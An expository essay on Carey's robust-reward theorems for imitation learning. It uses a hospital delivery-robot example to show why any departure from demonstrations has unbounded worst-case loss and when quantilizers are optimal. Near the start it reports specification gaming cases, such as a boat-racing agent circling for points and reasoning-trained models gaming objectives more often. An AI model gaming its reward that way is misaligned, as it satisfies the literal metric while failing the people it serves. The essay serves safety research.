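# Imitation learning and the unbounded implicit loss of departing from demonstrated actions

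## Demonstrations, explicit reward and implicit reward

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to do a task from records of someone else doing it. The records are called demonstrations, and the person doing the task is called the demonstrator. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the examples of driving a car and holding a conversation, which people can demonstrate but for which a good numerical objective is hard to write.

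In many projects, the designer has both a written objective that covers part of what matters and demonstrations by a person who took care of the rest. One way to combine them is to start from the demonstrations and let the system improve on them by the written objective. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the unwritten part may be any function that looks acceptable on average under the demonstrations, every strategy other than exact imitation may perform arbitrarily badly. The proof is short, and its assumptions are the most interesting part.

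### Policies, rewards and ways of learning

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It maps each situation to an action or to an action distribution, which gives the probability of taking each available action. A reward function assigns a number to each action, or more generally to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the designer prefers. Reinforcement learning is a class of methods that search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually by trial and error.

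Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. The inputs are recorded situations, the labels are the demonstrator's actions, and training adjusts the policy until its predictions match the labels. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that does well by that function.

A policy that maximises a badly chosen reward can be useless. One of Carey's opening examples is a program trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners, which increased its score by circling through a single boost and never finished the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning that teaches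 language models to reason before they answer raised the rate of such behaviour by between 32% and 170% across four pairs of open-source models. Common countermeasures applied at the time of use did not fully remove it.

There are limits to how fully a designer can specify a reward function. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that robots outside the factory meet more combinations of tasks and constraints than anyone can list in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise models the designer's true reward as too complex to codify exactly. Carey takes it as given that the written reward will differ from the true one and asks what a designer can still guarantee.

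### A hospital porter and three routes

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. Route A follows the basement service corridor and takes nine minutes. Route B follows the main corridor and takes eight. Route C cuts through intensive care and takes five. The designer scores each trip by how many minutes under ten it takes. A human porter has done the job for years, and the hospital knows how often she takes each route.

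| Action | Route | Trip time | Porter's frequency (D) | Explicit reward (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basement corridor | 9 minutes | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | Main corridor | 8 minutes | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | Through intensive care | 5 minutes | 0.1 | 5 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all trips are alike, so the porter's choice on a given day does not depend on anything the robot cannot see.

The score measures only speed. A robot in intensive care may wake patients or carry an infection from bed to bed. The basement corridor runs past the blood bank, where the porter picks up returned units on her way, a benefit the designer didn't think to score. So any of the three routes may have good or bad effects that the score leaves out.

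### The robust reward problem

Carey calls this kind of situation a robust reward problem. It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a set of possible implicit rewards, and a demonstration distribution D. The explicit reward is the function the designer wrote down. D gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action, here (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). An implicit reward I is what must be added to U to get what the designer really cares about, so the performance of an action a is U(a) + I(a). The implicit loss is −I.

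Carey defined both U and I himself in his version of the game Video Pinball. U is the in-game score, and I is a penalty proportional to the share of time the ball is trapped between two bumpers, a trick that scores well but that the imagined designer dislikes. The learning system receives U and some examples of human play, but not I.

The distribution D comes from earlier work on quantilizers, strategies that sample from the top fraction of D, ranked by explicit reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Jessica Taylor's article on quantilizers, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. In the hospital, the weights come from the porter's habits.

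On each trip the robot draws a route from its strategy S, which is again a list of probabilities over the actions. Behaviour cloning, if it worked perfectly, would give S = D. Reinforcement learning on the explicit reward alone would give S = (0, 0, 1), so the robot would take the intensive care route on every trip and get 5 points each time.

To compare strategies one needs a way of handling the unknown I. It would be possible to put probabilities on the candidates. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), for example, a robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, infers a distribution over true rewards, and plans to avoid states whose value is very uncertain. Carey assigns no probabilities and looks at the worst case. The guarantee of a strategy is its lowest expected performance over all the implicit rewards that the assumptions allow, and the best strategy is the one with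 the highest guarantee:

$$\max_{S}\;\min_{I}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\,[\,U(a)+I(a)\,]$$

The order of the two operations matters. In effect, an adversary reads the strategy S and then chooses the implicit reward I that hurts it most. The adversary knows the probability of each route but not which one the robot will draw on a given trip, so a strategy that spreads its probability over several routes can be harder to hurt than one that always takes the same route.

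If the implicit reward I can be any function, no strategy's performance can be guaranteed. If I is −m on all three routes, every strategy's expected performance is its expected explicit reward minus m, and m can be arbitrarily large. This applies even to exact imitation of the porter, since nothing so far rules out that she does terrible harm on every trip. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption that relates I to the demonstrations.

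### k-adequate demonstrations

Carey's assumption is that the demonstrations are k-adequate, for some number k that is not negative. This means that the expected implicit reward under the demonstrator's own behaviour is at least −k:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;\ge\;-k$$

The reasoning behind this assumption is that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the written instructions, but must then respect it when demonstrating the job. If the hospital's designer forgets to write "do not disturb patients", the assumption still holds as long as the porter does not disturb them much.

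Suppose k = 0.5, so that the hidden harm in the porter's trips, net of hidden benefits, is worth at most half a minute of delay per trip. The expected explicit reward of imitation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.8. Its expected implicit reward is at least −0.5 by assumption, so its expected performance is at least 1.3 for every I that the assumption allows. This bound is tight, because an implicit reward of −0.5 on every route is allowed and makes expected performance exactly 1.3.

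The porter need not score well by the designer's measure. She takes the slowest route half the time, but this does not affect k, because U does not appear in the condition. The condition depends on how much goes wrong, on average, in ways the designer did not write down.

Teachers may not be as reliable as the rationale supposes. The porter may carry infections without knowing it, which would make her trips worse than the hospital believes and the true k larger than 0.5. Her trips also give no evidence about requirements that apply only to the robot. For example, its wheels may damage a cable that she steps over. The guarantee of 1.3 therefore depends on how well k was judged.

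### A limit on the average only

The condition restricts one number, the average of I under D, and leaves the separate values of I free. With k = 0.5, all of these implicit rewards are admissible:

| Implicit reward on A | On B | On C | Average under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −55 | −0.5 |

In the middle row, the whole loss is on the route through intensive care. The porter takes that route one time in ten, so a loss of 5 there averages 0.5. In the bottom row, the loss on C is eleven times larger, but a hidden benefit on the basement route offsets it. Imitation performs equally well in all three cases. A strategy that takes the routes in other proportions does not, and how badly it can do depends on whether we allow implicit rewards like those in the bottom row, where large benefits offset large losses.

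A convenient measure of how far a strategy departs from the demonstrator is the density ratio S(a)/D(a), which is how many times more often the system takes action a than the demonstrator does. It enters through a simple rearrangement. If the robot takes only routes that the porter also takes, its expected implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;=\;\sum_{a} D(a)\,\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\,I(a)$$

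The robot's average is the porter's average with each term multiplied by the density ratio. When the robot imitates the porter, every ratio is 1. If it always goes through intensive care, the ratio is 10 on C and 0 on A and B, so its expected implicit loss in the middle row is 5, ten times the porter's.

The ratio makes sense only on the support of D, the set of actions to which D gives positive probability. Suppose there is a fourth route, through an operating theatre, that the porter never takes. D is zero for that route, so it contributes nothing to the porter's average, and k-adequacy does not limit the value of I there. A robot that takes the route even once in a thousand trips has no guarantee without a further assumption.

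Practitioners use the same ratio to estimate how well a policy trained on a fixed set of records would have performed. They reweight the records by how much more likely the new policy is to take each action than the policy that produced the records. Murphy warns that this works well only when the two policies are similar.

### Tasks of many steps

The hospital example involves a single decision, but driving a car or playing a game involves thousands. Carey's framework handles these cases by treating a whole policy as the "action" and U and I as totals over an episode. In his version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the explicit reward is how far right the car is, and the true performance is −1 for every time step until it reaches the goal. The demonstrations were 901 recorded runs played by hand.

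Treating a whole plan as a single action doesn't complicate the algebra, and it lets implicit reward attach to a pattern of steps as well as to single steps. People may not mind one trip through intensive care in a night, but they would mind twenty. If an action is a plan for a whole night shift with twenty trips, I can give that plan a large loss without giving any to the separate trips.

However, three routes and twenty trips make about 3.5 billion plans, of which the porter will use a tiny fraction in her career, so the records are too few to estimate D plan by plan. The density ratios also multiply across trips, so a departure that looks mild on each trip can be extreme for some whole plans. Suppose the porter draws each route independently, and the robot does the same but takes C with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The ratio for C is 2 on one trip, but for the plan that takes C on all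 twenty trips it is 2 to the power 20, a little over a million.

### What implicit reward is not

Implicit reward is different from noise in a measured reward, though the two are easy to confuse. If the robot's clock runs a little fast on some trips and a little slow on others, the errors cancel over many trips and the average reading approaches the true U. But more data on trip times will never account for woken patients, because even a perfect clock does not register them.

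Systematic measurement error is more closely related to implicit reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the reward that a system observes can differ from the true reward in certain "corrupt" states, and the two agree everywhere else. One could write this difference as an implicit reward, although an implicit reward in Carey's sense requires no measurement fault and may be non-zero for every action.

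Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is closer still to Carey's setting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the task of inferring, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts obey. In the hospital, such a method might infer that some area is off limits. Carey's framework makes no such inference. It uses the demonstrations only to set a limit on an average, and what is left implicit may be a benefit as well as a prohibition.

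Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the total reward, U + I, which requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses. In a common model that Murphy describes, the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. If the porter's habits are taken at face value, this model implies that A's total reward exceeds C's by ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6 points. Since C's explicit reward is 4 points higher than A's, A's implicit reward must be about 5.6 points higher than C's, and the robot should avoid intensive care. These conclusions do not follow from k-adequacy, which an implicit reward of −0.5 on every route also satisfies. In that case, C is the best route.

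The same model cannot determine k. Adding ten points to the total reward of every route leaves the porter's choice probabilities unchanged, so her choices show only the differences in reward between routes. Since k concerns the overall level of reward, someone who knows what happens on her trips has to supply it.

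## Why any departure from the demonstrations can be arbitrarily costly

The guarantee of 1.3 for a robot that imitates the porter exactly is a case of Carey's Theorem 9. If S = D, then every k-adequate implicit reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,U(a)+I(a)\,]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,U(a)\,]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,U(a)\,]-k$$

Theorem 10 applies to any strategy S that differs from D. If the implicit reward can be any function on the actions, then for any level of performance, however low, some k-adequate implicit reward makes the expected performance of S fall below that level.

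### A loss on one route and a gain on another

The proof needs only two actions. The probabilities in S and in D both add up to 1, so a strategy that takes some action more often than the demonstrator must take another one less often. Call the first action a⁺ and the second a⁻, and suppose for now that the demonstrator takes a⁺ at least sometimes. Choose a positive number α and set

$$I(a^+)=-\frac{\alpha}{D(a^+)},\qquad I(a^-)=\frac{\alpha}{D(a^-)},\qquad I(a)=0\ \text{ for all other actions}$$

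Under D, the first action contributes −α to the average and the second contributes +α. The average is zero, so the demonstrations are k-adequate whatever k is. Under S, the density ratio multiplies each contribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;=\;\alpha\left(\frac{S(a^-)}{D(a^-)}-\frac{S(a^+)}{D(a^+)}\right)$$

The ratio for a⁻ is below 1 and the ratio for a⁺ is above 1, so the bracket is negative. Doubling α doubles the loss under S and leaves the demonstrator's average at zero. Since α can be arbitrarily large, the loss can be too.

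Suppose the hospital's robot uses S = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Compared with the porter, it shifts one trip in ten from the basement route to the intensive care route. Then a⁺ is route C and a⁻ is route A, and the implicit rewards are −10α on C and 2α on A. The table also includes a robot that shifts only one trip in a hundred.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 2α | 0 | −10α | |
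| Contribution under D = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | α | 0 | −α | 0 |
| Contribution under S = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.8α | 0 | −2α | −1.2α |
| Contribution under S = (0.49, 0.4, 0.11) | 0.98α | 0 | −1.1α | −0.12α |

The bolder robot forgoes 0.2α of the hidden benefit in the basement and adds α of hidden harm in intensive care. Its expected explicit reward is 2.2, higher than the porter's 1.8, but its expected performance is 2.2 − 1.2α, which is −9.8 when α = 10.

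The timid robot has an expected explicit reward of 1.84. To bring its total expected reward down to −9.8 as well, α has to be 97, which means an implicit reward of −970 on C and 194 on A. These values are more extreme, but the assumptions also allow them. A smaller departure needs a larger α to reach the same loss, but a large enough α always exists, so by the standard of the guarantee, the timid robot is no safer than the bold one.

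A robot that avoids intensive care entirely, with S = (0.6, 0.4, 0), can do just as badly. It takes A too often and neglects C, so the construction puts −2α on A and 10α on C, and the expected implicit reward is again −1.2α. Such rewards might arise if nurses in intensive care hand the porter urgent samples as she passes, and the basement trips expose the blood to heat. A robot that always takes A, the porter's favourite route, does worse still, at −2α, because copying her most frequent choice doesn't reproduce how often she takes each route.

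Better demonstrations do not help either. The construction uses an average of exactly zero, so it applies even to a flawless porter with k = 0. It also works if we know that the hidden effects of her trips are good on average. If that average must be at least 100, we can add 100 to the implicit reward of every route. This raises the averages under S and D equally, and α can still grow without limit.

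The theorem holds for every S that differs from D. The assumption is a single linear inequality in the values of I, and the expected implicit reward of S is also linear in those values. A linear function is bounded below where such an inequality holds only if it is a non-negative multiple of the function in the inequality. For the expected implicit reward of S to be bounded below, the list S would therefore have to be a multiple of the list D. Since both lists add up to 1, they would have to be equal.

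### Actions the demonstrator never takes

The construction divides by D(a⁺), so it fails when the demonstrator never takes a⁺. Carey's Theorem 6b covers this case with an easier proof. The proof assigns an implicit reward of −m to a⁺ and zero to every other action. The demonstrator's expected implicit reward is then zero, while that of S is −m·S(a⁺), which has no lower limit because m can be any positive number.

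Here no gain has to offset the loss, so Theorem 6b still holds when the implicit reward is never positive. That assumption restores a guarantee for some strategies on the support of D.

The hospital cannot infer from a frequency of zero why the porter stays away from the operating theatre. The theatre may be sterile, or its door may have been locked for years. In the second case the route would be harmless, but the hospital has to learn that from a source other than her trips.

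The theorem also covers whole plans, where it is easy to leave the support without noticing. Suppose the porter makes twenty trips a night and always takes exactly two of them through intensive care, because she knows the patients will put up with two. The robot chooses the route for each trip independently, with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). It matches her per-trip frequencies, but on about one night in three it goes through intensive care three or more times, which she never does. If implicit reward can depend on a whole night's trips, the robot is not imitating her and has no guarantee.

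### What "minus infinity" means here

In the printed version of Theorem 10, some k-adequate implicit reward gives a performance "= −∞". That cannot be literally right. An implicit reward assigns an ordinary number to each action, and the weighted average of finitely many ordinary numbers is an ordinary number. Each implicit reward in the proof gives S a finite performance, and only the worst case over all of them has no lower limit:

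$$\inf_{I\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[I]\,\ge\,-k}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\,[\,U(a)+I(a)\,]\;=\;-\infty\qquad\text{for every } S\neq D$$

Here inf is the greatest lower bound, used instead of the minimum because no single implicit reward is worst. In the proof, Carey builds a new implicit reward for each target level, which supports using inf.

A real hospital has one implicit reward, whatever it is, and the loss of a robot working there is finite. The lack of a bound still matters in practice because the designer doesn't know any upper limit on that loss in advance.

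The corrected statement also exposes a weakness of the criterion, which gives every strategy except exact imitation the same guarantee, −∞. The robot that moves one trip in a hundred therefore ties with the robot that always goes through intensive care. Most people would think the first robot is safer, and I think they would be right, but that judgment relies on a belief about I that is not part of k-adequacy. For example, if α cannot exceed 10, the first robot loses at most 1.2 under this construction and the second at most 12. Limits on the size or variance of the implicit reward make that intuition precise.

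### Continuous actions

A steering wheel can be at any angle within its range, so a human driver's angles follow a probability density, and the probability of any one exact angle is zero. A system that picks a single angle therefore always picks an action with D(a) = 0, and Theorem 6b applies. Carey draws this conclusion for every pure strategy, meaning one that settles on a single action.

This includes systems that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of explicit reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. The resemblance term makes such a system choose a steering angle close to those that human drivers choose, but this doesn't guarantee safety, because the system still puts all its probability on one angle.

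Carey's own imitator could depart from the demonstrations in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The human demonstrators had two keys for each of three joints, so they could apply a force of −1, 0 or +1 to each joint. The trained imitator applied the average of its predictions at each joint. If it predicted +1 and 0 with equal probability, it applied 0.5, a force the demonstrators could not apply.

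Requiring the hidden loss to be continuous is not enough to restore the guarantee. One can reasonably object that a loss at exactly 3.7 degrees and none at 3.6999 is absurd, and that any realistic loss would spread to nearby angles that human drivers do use. But a continuous loss can still be a smooth spike around the chosen angle, and if the spike gets narrower as it gets deeper, it adds little to the human driver's average loss. Excluding such spikes requires a fixed limit on how fast the implicit reward can change with the angle, which is an additional assumption about I.

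Randomising alone does not bound the loss. Suppose the system also draws its angle from a density, but not the same density as the driver's. Then it picks angles in some range more often than the driver does, and angles in another range less often. We can put a uniform loss on the first range and a uniform gain on the second, and repeat the proof of Theorem 10 with ranges in place of single actions.

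### Effects that reach far beyond the task

A hospital errand cannot do unlimited harm or good, which is the most obvious objection to the theorem, but for practical purposes very large values are as bad as unlimited ones. If the implicit reward of a route can be anywhere between minus a million and plus a million, α can reach 100,000. The bold robot then risks an expected loss of 120,000 per trip to gain an extra 0.4 in explicit reward.

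Carey and Taylor have both argued that implicit rewards can be very large in both directions, because actions have downstream effects. A robot that holds up a nurse for ten seconds changes when she leaves work, whom she meets on the way home, and everything that follows. For a fully general, autonomous task, Carey thinks it apt to treat the implicit reward as unbounded above and below, because such effects may spread as far as anything the action can physically influence.

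Taylor's concern, which is closer to the proof, is that most ordinary human actions may be very good or very bad in the long run, with the good and the bad roughly in balance. A system that takes the same actions in different proportions could keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that used to offset it. This is a larger-scale version of the construction with routes A and C.

The short post *Massive consequences* proposes that the unintended effects of a choice are so much larger than the intended ones that the choice is almost as likely to turn out badly as to turn out well. I find this plausible, but large effects alone don't make a departure from the demonstrations costly in expectation. Under this hypothesis, the unintended effects add variance but no expected harm, so the choice's expected value stays as positive as one thought. A reader of the post connects this with the philosopher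 Hilary Greaves's work on cluelessness, the problem of how to choose when one cannot foresee the long-run effects of one's actions.

Suppose a coin toss for each route decides whether its downstream effects are worth +1000 or −1000. Before the tosses, the expected implicit reward is zero for the porter and for every robot, so the bold robot keeps its advantage of 0.4. The departure is bad in expectation only if the trips it adds tend to be worse than the trips it gives up. A robot with a stopwatch cannot select for worse trips. A system that could predict long chains of consequences might do so if its explicit reward favoured the harmful ones. Taylor raises the possibility that a superintelligent system could make such predictions.

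Downstream effects this large also make k-adequacy harder to believe. In three of the eight possible outcomes of the coin tosses, the porter's own average is −200 or lower, and imitation copies that loss. A defender of imitation can reply by defining I as the difference from what the porter's trips bring about on average, which makes k zero. Theorem 9 then gives a weaker guarantee, that expected performance, measured relative to the porter's hidden effects, does not fall below her explicit reward. How good those effects are in absolute terms remains unknown.

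### Knowing more than an average

A hospital usually knows more about its corridors than one average, and someone may object that the theorem leaves this extra knowledge out. I think that describes the theorem correctly, and it suggests a way to use it. Anyone who claims that a departure from the demonstrations is safe must be relying on some further fact about the implicit reward, so we can ask what that fact is and which departures it covers.

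Stuart Armstrong considers one such fact in *All I know is Goodhart*. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal behind it once people optimise for the measure. Armstrong's example is a factory that should make nails but is rewarded for making straight pieces of metal. If we expect the law to apply, we expect the policy that maximises the measure to serve the true goal less well than some default policy would.

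In the hospital, the policy that maximises the explicit reward always takes route C, and the default is the porter. Armstrong's condition becomes

$$1.8+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;>\;5+I(C)$$

The implicit reward of C must therefore be more than 3.2 below the porter's average. From this we can infer that something is wrong with intensive care, but not what it is.

Even so, this fact makes one kind of departure safe. The porter's average performance combines her trips through C with her other trips, so if the trips through C are worse than average, the others must be better. A robot that drops C and keeps A and B in her proportions, five to four, therefore outperforms her under every implicit reward that fits the condition, and is guaranteed at least her 1.3. The theorem no longer applies because we now know more than an average.

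The robot loses this safety if it drops C but uses A and B in a slightly different proportion, such as 0.6 and 0.4. An implicit reward of −2α on A, 2.5α on B and −4 on C satisfies both Armstrong's condition and k-adequacy with k = 0.5, and gives the robot −0.2α. A reader of Armstrong's post made the similar but general point that if the gap between measure and goal can be any function, knowing that one policy is bad teaches us little about the others, and the optimiser will find a different policy that exploits the measure just as badly.

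The hospital could also watch the robot and correct it. If the designer forgot a benefit of the basement trips, someone might notice returned blood units piling up, stop the robot and add the missing item to the score. Theorem 10 doesn't account for such corrections, because it applies to a fixed strategy. But correction works only if people notice the effect in time. Nobody will trace an infection three wards away to a change of corridor, and a single trip may do great harm before anyone notices a problem.

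### Worst cases and probable cases

In the proof, an adversary sets the implicit rewards to make a particular robot perform badly, which real hospitals do not do. A Bayesian would assign probabilities to the possible implicit rewards and choose the strategy with the highest expected performance, so an implicit reward of −970 on one route would be weighted by its probability.

Armstrong gives the cleanest version of this position in his post. Suppose we consider every implicit reward exactly as probable as its negative, in which gains and losses are swapped. Then the implicit reward that gives the bold robot −1.2α cancels with the one that gives it +1.2α. All the implicit terms drop out of the expectation, so the best strategy is to maximise the explicit reward, which means the robot should always go through intensive care. Armstrong does not recommend this conclusion. It depends on the symmetry,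 which he breaks by adding the condition about the default policy.

Let p be the probability of the harmful implicit reward minus the probability of its twin, and ignore all other implicit rewards. The bold robot gains 0.4 in explicit reward and loses 1.2αp in expected implicit reward, so the departure is a bad bet when αp exceeds one third. If α is 1000, a p of one in three thousand is enough to cancel the gain. An answer to the theorem therefore has to show that the probability of large implicit losses shrinks faster than their size grows, not just that it is low.

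For the timid robot, the gain is 0.04 and the expected loss is 0.12αp, so it breaks even at the same one third. Its departure is one tenth the size of the bold one, so the gain and the expected loss are one tenth as large. A Bayesian who approves of the small departure should prefer the larger one in the same direction, and should keep increasing it until the robot has no trips left to move. In this example, the worst-case criterion allows no departure, and the expected-value criterion allows either none or as much as possible.

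The usual objection to the Bayesian approach is that the probabilities need a source. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that maximising expected value is clearly right only if the distribution over objectives is correct, or at least expresses exactly what one believes. The distribution in an actual system will meet neither condition. Many Bayesian results need only the weaker assumption that one of the candidate objectives is true, but this too is hard to defend for something as complicated as human preferences.

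Including the true objective among the candidates may not be enough. Demski roughly calculates that it needs more than half the total weight before it is certain to have any influence. With less, some plan may score so well on all the other candidates that the system accepts the worst possible result on the true one. He adds that the real situation should be better, because candidates that seem plausible to people will tend to agree with the true objective about many things.

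The problem gets worse the harder a system optimises. The *AISC team report* points out that the best-scoring actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. There the system depends heavily on its prior, the probabilities it started with, which is notoriously difficult to specify. In the hospital, the porter's habits make route C both the fastest and the one with the fewest trips to learn from.

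Worst-case reasoning does not require us to believe that the hospital is malicious. In the discussion below his post, Demski explains that a robust property holds for all of a range of possibilities, and that an adversary is a convenient way to describe "for all". Someone who wants such a property may accept a lower expected value to get it. However, the usefulness of this approach depends on the range. If the range contains every function, the worst case is so bad that it obscures everything else one might want to know about a strategy.

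Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* also uses worst-case reasoning but reaches a much less extreme answer. It assumes that an estimate of the true objective is accurate on average over a base distribution, and lets an adversary choose the true objective within that limit. The best strategy is then a quantilizer, provided that its guaranteed value is positive. Taylor notes that the worst true objective in her problem never exceeds the estimate, so the adversary never makes an action better than it looks. Under k-adequacy, the condition in Carey's theorem, the adversary does make some actions better than they look, because a gain on a neglected action allows a larger loss on a favoured one. I think this is the best reason to attribute the extreme result in Theorem 10 to unlimited compensation between gains and losses rather than to worst-case reasoning itself.

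### Departures in practice

Theorem 10 does not imply that departures usually turn out badly, and one in Carey's experiments turned out well. In his version of Hopper, true performance depends on staying up and moving forward, while the explicit reward is the average forward lean at the ankle. He treats the implicit reward as unbounded, so no quantilizer has a guarantee. Yet the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human runs, ranked by lean, performed substantially better than the plain imitator. Quantilizers that kept a larger fraction of the runs improved little on imitation.

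The explanation is that, in the human runs, leaning forward went together with performing well, so the runs with the most lean were better runs to imitate. A short formula expresses the general point. If S stays within the support of D, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\,[\,I(a)\,]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[\,I(a)\,]\;=\;\mathrm{Cov}_{D}\!\left(\frac{S(a)}{D(a)},\,I(a)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance, under the demonstrator's frequencies, between the density ratio and the implicit reward. It is negative when the system favours actions with low implicit reward and positive when it favours those with high implicit reward. The adversary in the proof always makes it negative. In ordinary tasks it may be positive or negative, and the demonstrations can provide evidence about which if someone also measures true performance.

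In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, where hidden effects can only be losses and the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee. Having a guarantee was therefore a poor predictor of success in these three games. Each quantilizer had only five training runs, so the results are weak evidence. They do fit the theory in that, in all three games, the system that simply maximised the explicit reward scored high on that reward but badly on the true measure, where the quantilizers beat it.

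Carey gives two reasons why practice may depart from the theorems. The learner sees only a sample of demonstrations, not D itself, and it only approximates the strategy it aims for. One could therefore object that nobody can meet the condition S = D. Suppose the hospital's records show the porter on A in 51% of trips, on B in 39% and on C in 10%, and the robot copies those figures. An implicit reward of −2α on A and 2.5α on B gives the robot an average of −0.045α. Because its strategy differs slightly from the porter's true frequencies, Theorem 10, read literally, gives it no guarantee.

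I think this shows only that imitation learned from finitely many records needs a limit on the separate values of I, as a cautious optimiser does, while exact imitation needs none. The learned imitator and the optimiser may still differ greatly in how strong a limit they need. One could instead reject the criterion as absurd, since a criterion that no imitator anyone could build would meet seems useless.

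### Imitating a bad demonstrator

Exact imitation has the best guarantee under Carey's assumptions, but that guarantee may be very poor. If the porter spreads infections and the true k is 50, the guarantee is 1.8 − 50 = −48.2. Imitation is still best because every other strategy's guarantee is −∞, but a robot that imitates the porter may spread infections as she does.

The hospital can also leave the robot in its charging bay. In Carey's framework, this is no better than the operating theatre, because the porter never does it and so nothing limits its implicit reward. But the hospital may know what happens when the robot stays put, since everything remains as it was before the robot arrived. If we count that outcome as zero, staying put has a better guarantee than imitating the porter whenever k exceeds 1.8. Taylor's version of the problem includes this choice, and her agent acts only if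 it can guarantee a positive value.

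## When the implicit reward is bounded on one side

The proof of Theorem 10 uses an arbitrarily large hidden loss and an arbitrarily large hidden gain that offsets it. If the designer can rule out large gains, the best strategy is a quantilizer. If the designer can rule out large losses instead, the best strategy is either plain optimisation or plain imitation, depending on how large the losses can be.

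### Hidden harms only

Suppose the hospital is sure that the designer left out only harms, so the implicit reward is zero or negative on every route. The penalty for trapping the ball in Video Pinball is an implicit reward of this kind. k-adequacy is then a much stronger assumption, because a benefit on one route can't offset a large loss on another. With k = 0.5, the porter's hidden losses average at most 0.5, so the loss on route C, which she takes one time in ten, is at most 5.

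Let r be the largest density ratio of a strategy S on the support of D. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[-I(a)]\;=\;\sum_a D(a)\,\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\,\bigl(-I(a)\bigr)\;\le\;r\sum_a D(a)\,\bigl(-I(a)\bigr)\;\le\;rk$$

The first inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one. This cannot decrease the sum, because no loss −I(a) is negative. When hidden gains are possible, some terms are negative, so the step fails.

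The adversary can reach the limit rk by putting a loss of k/D(a) on the action with the largest ratio and no loss anywhere else. The guarantee of S is therefore exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[\,U(a)\,]\;-\;k\,\max_a\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

The bold robot, with S = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), now has a guarantee of 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. The timid robot, with S = (0.49, 0.4, 0.11), has 1.84 − 0.55 = 1.29. Both guarantees are finite but still below imitation's 1.3.

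The bold robot could improve its guarantee. It takes route C twice as often as the porter, so its guarantee already includes the loss from a ratio of 2. It could also take B twice as often as she does without raising the largest ratio, and B is faster than A. With S = (0, 0.8, 0.2), the expected explicit reward is 2.6 and the guarantee is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6.

### The quantilizer and why it is optimal

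The strategy (0, 0.8, 0.2) is a quantilizer with q = 0.5. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by explicit reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the demonstrator's behaviour. It then samples from what it has kept, in the demonstrator's proportions:

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cut-off}\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cut-off}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it}\end{cases}$$

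When q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the demonstrator. As q approaches zero, it converges to the best action in the support. No density ratio exceeds 1/q (Carey's Lemma 4). The action at the cut-off gets only the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q.

No strategy that keeps the ratio at or below 1/q earns more explicit reward than the quantilizer. Under this limit, each action has a maximum probability of D(a)/q. To maximize explicit reward, we give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces the quantilizer. Any other strategy within the limit gives some action less than its maximum while putting probability on actions that rank no higher, so moving that probability to the first action never lowers the explicit reward.

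For any strategy on the support with largest ratio r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r earns at least as much explicit reward, and its worst hidden loss is no greater. Strategies that leave the support have no guarantee, so some quantilizer has the best guarantee. Taylor proved this in her 2016 article, and it appears as Theorem 6a in Carey's paper.

The choice of q still matters a great deal:

| q | Strategy on A, B, C | Expected explicit reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee with k = 0.5 |
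|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.33, 0.53, 0.13 | 2.07 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

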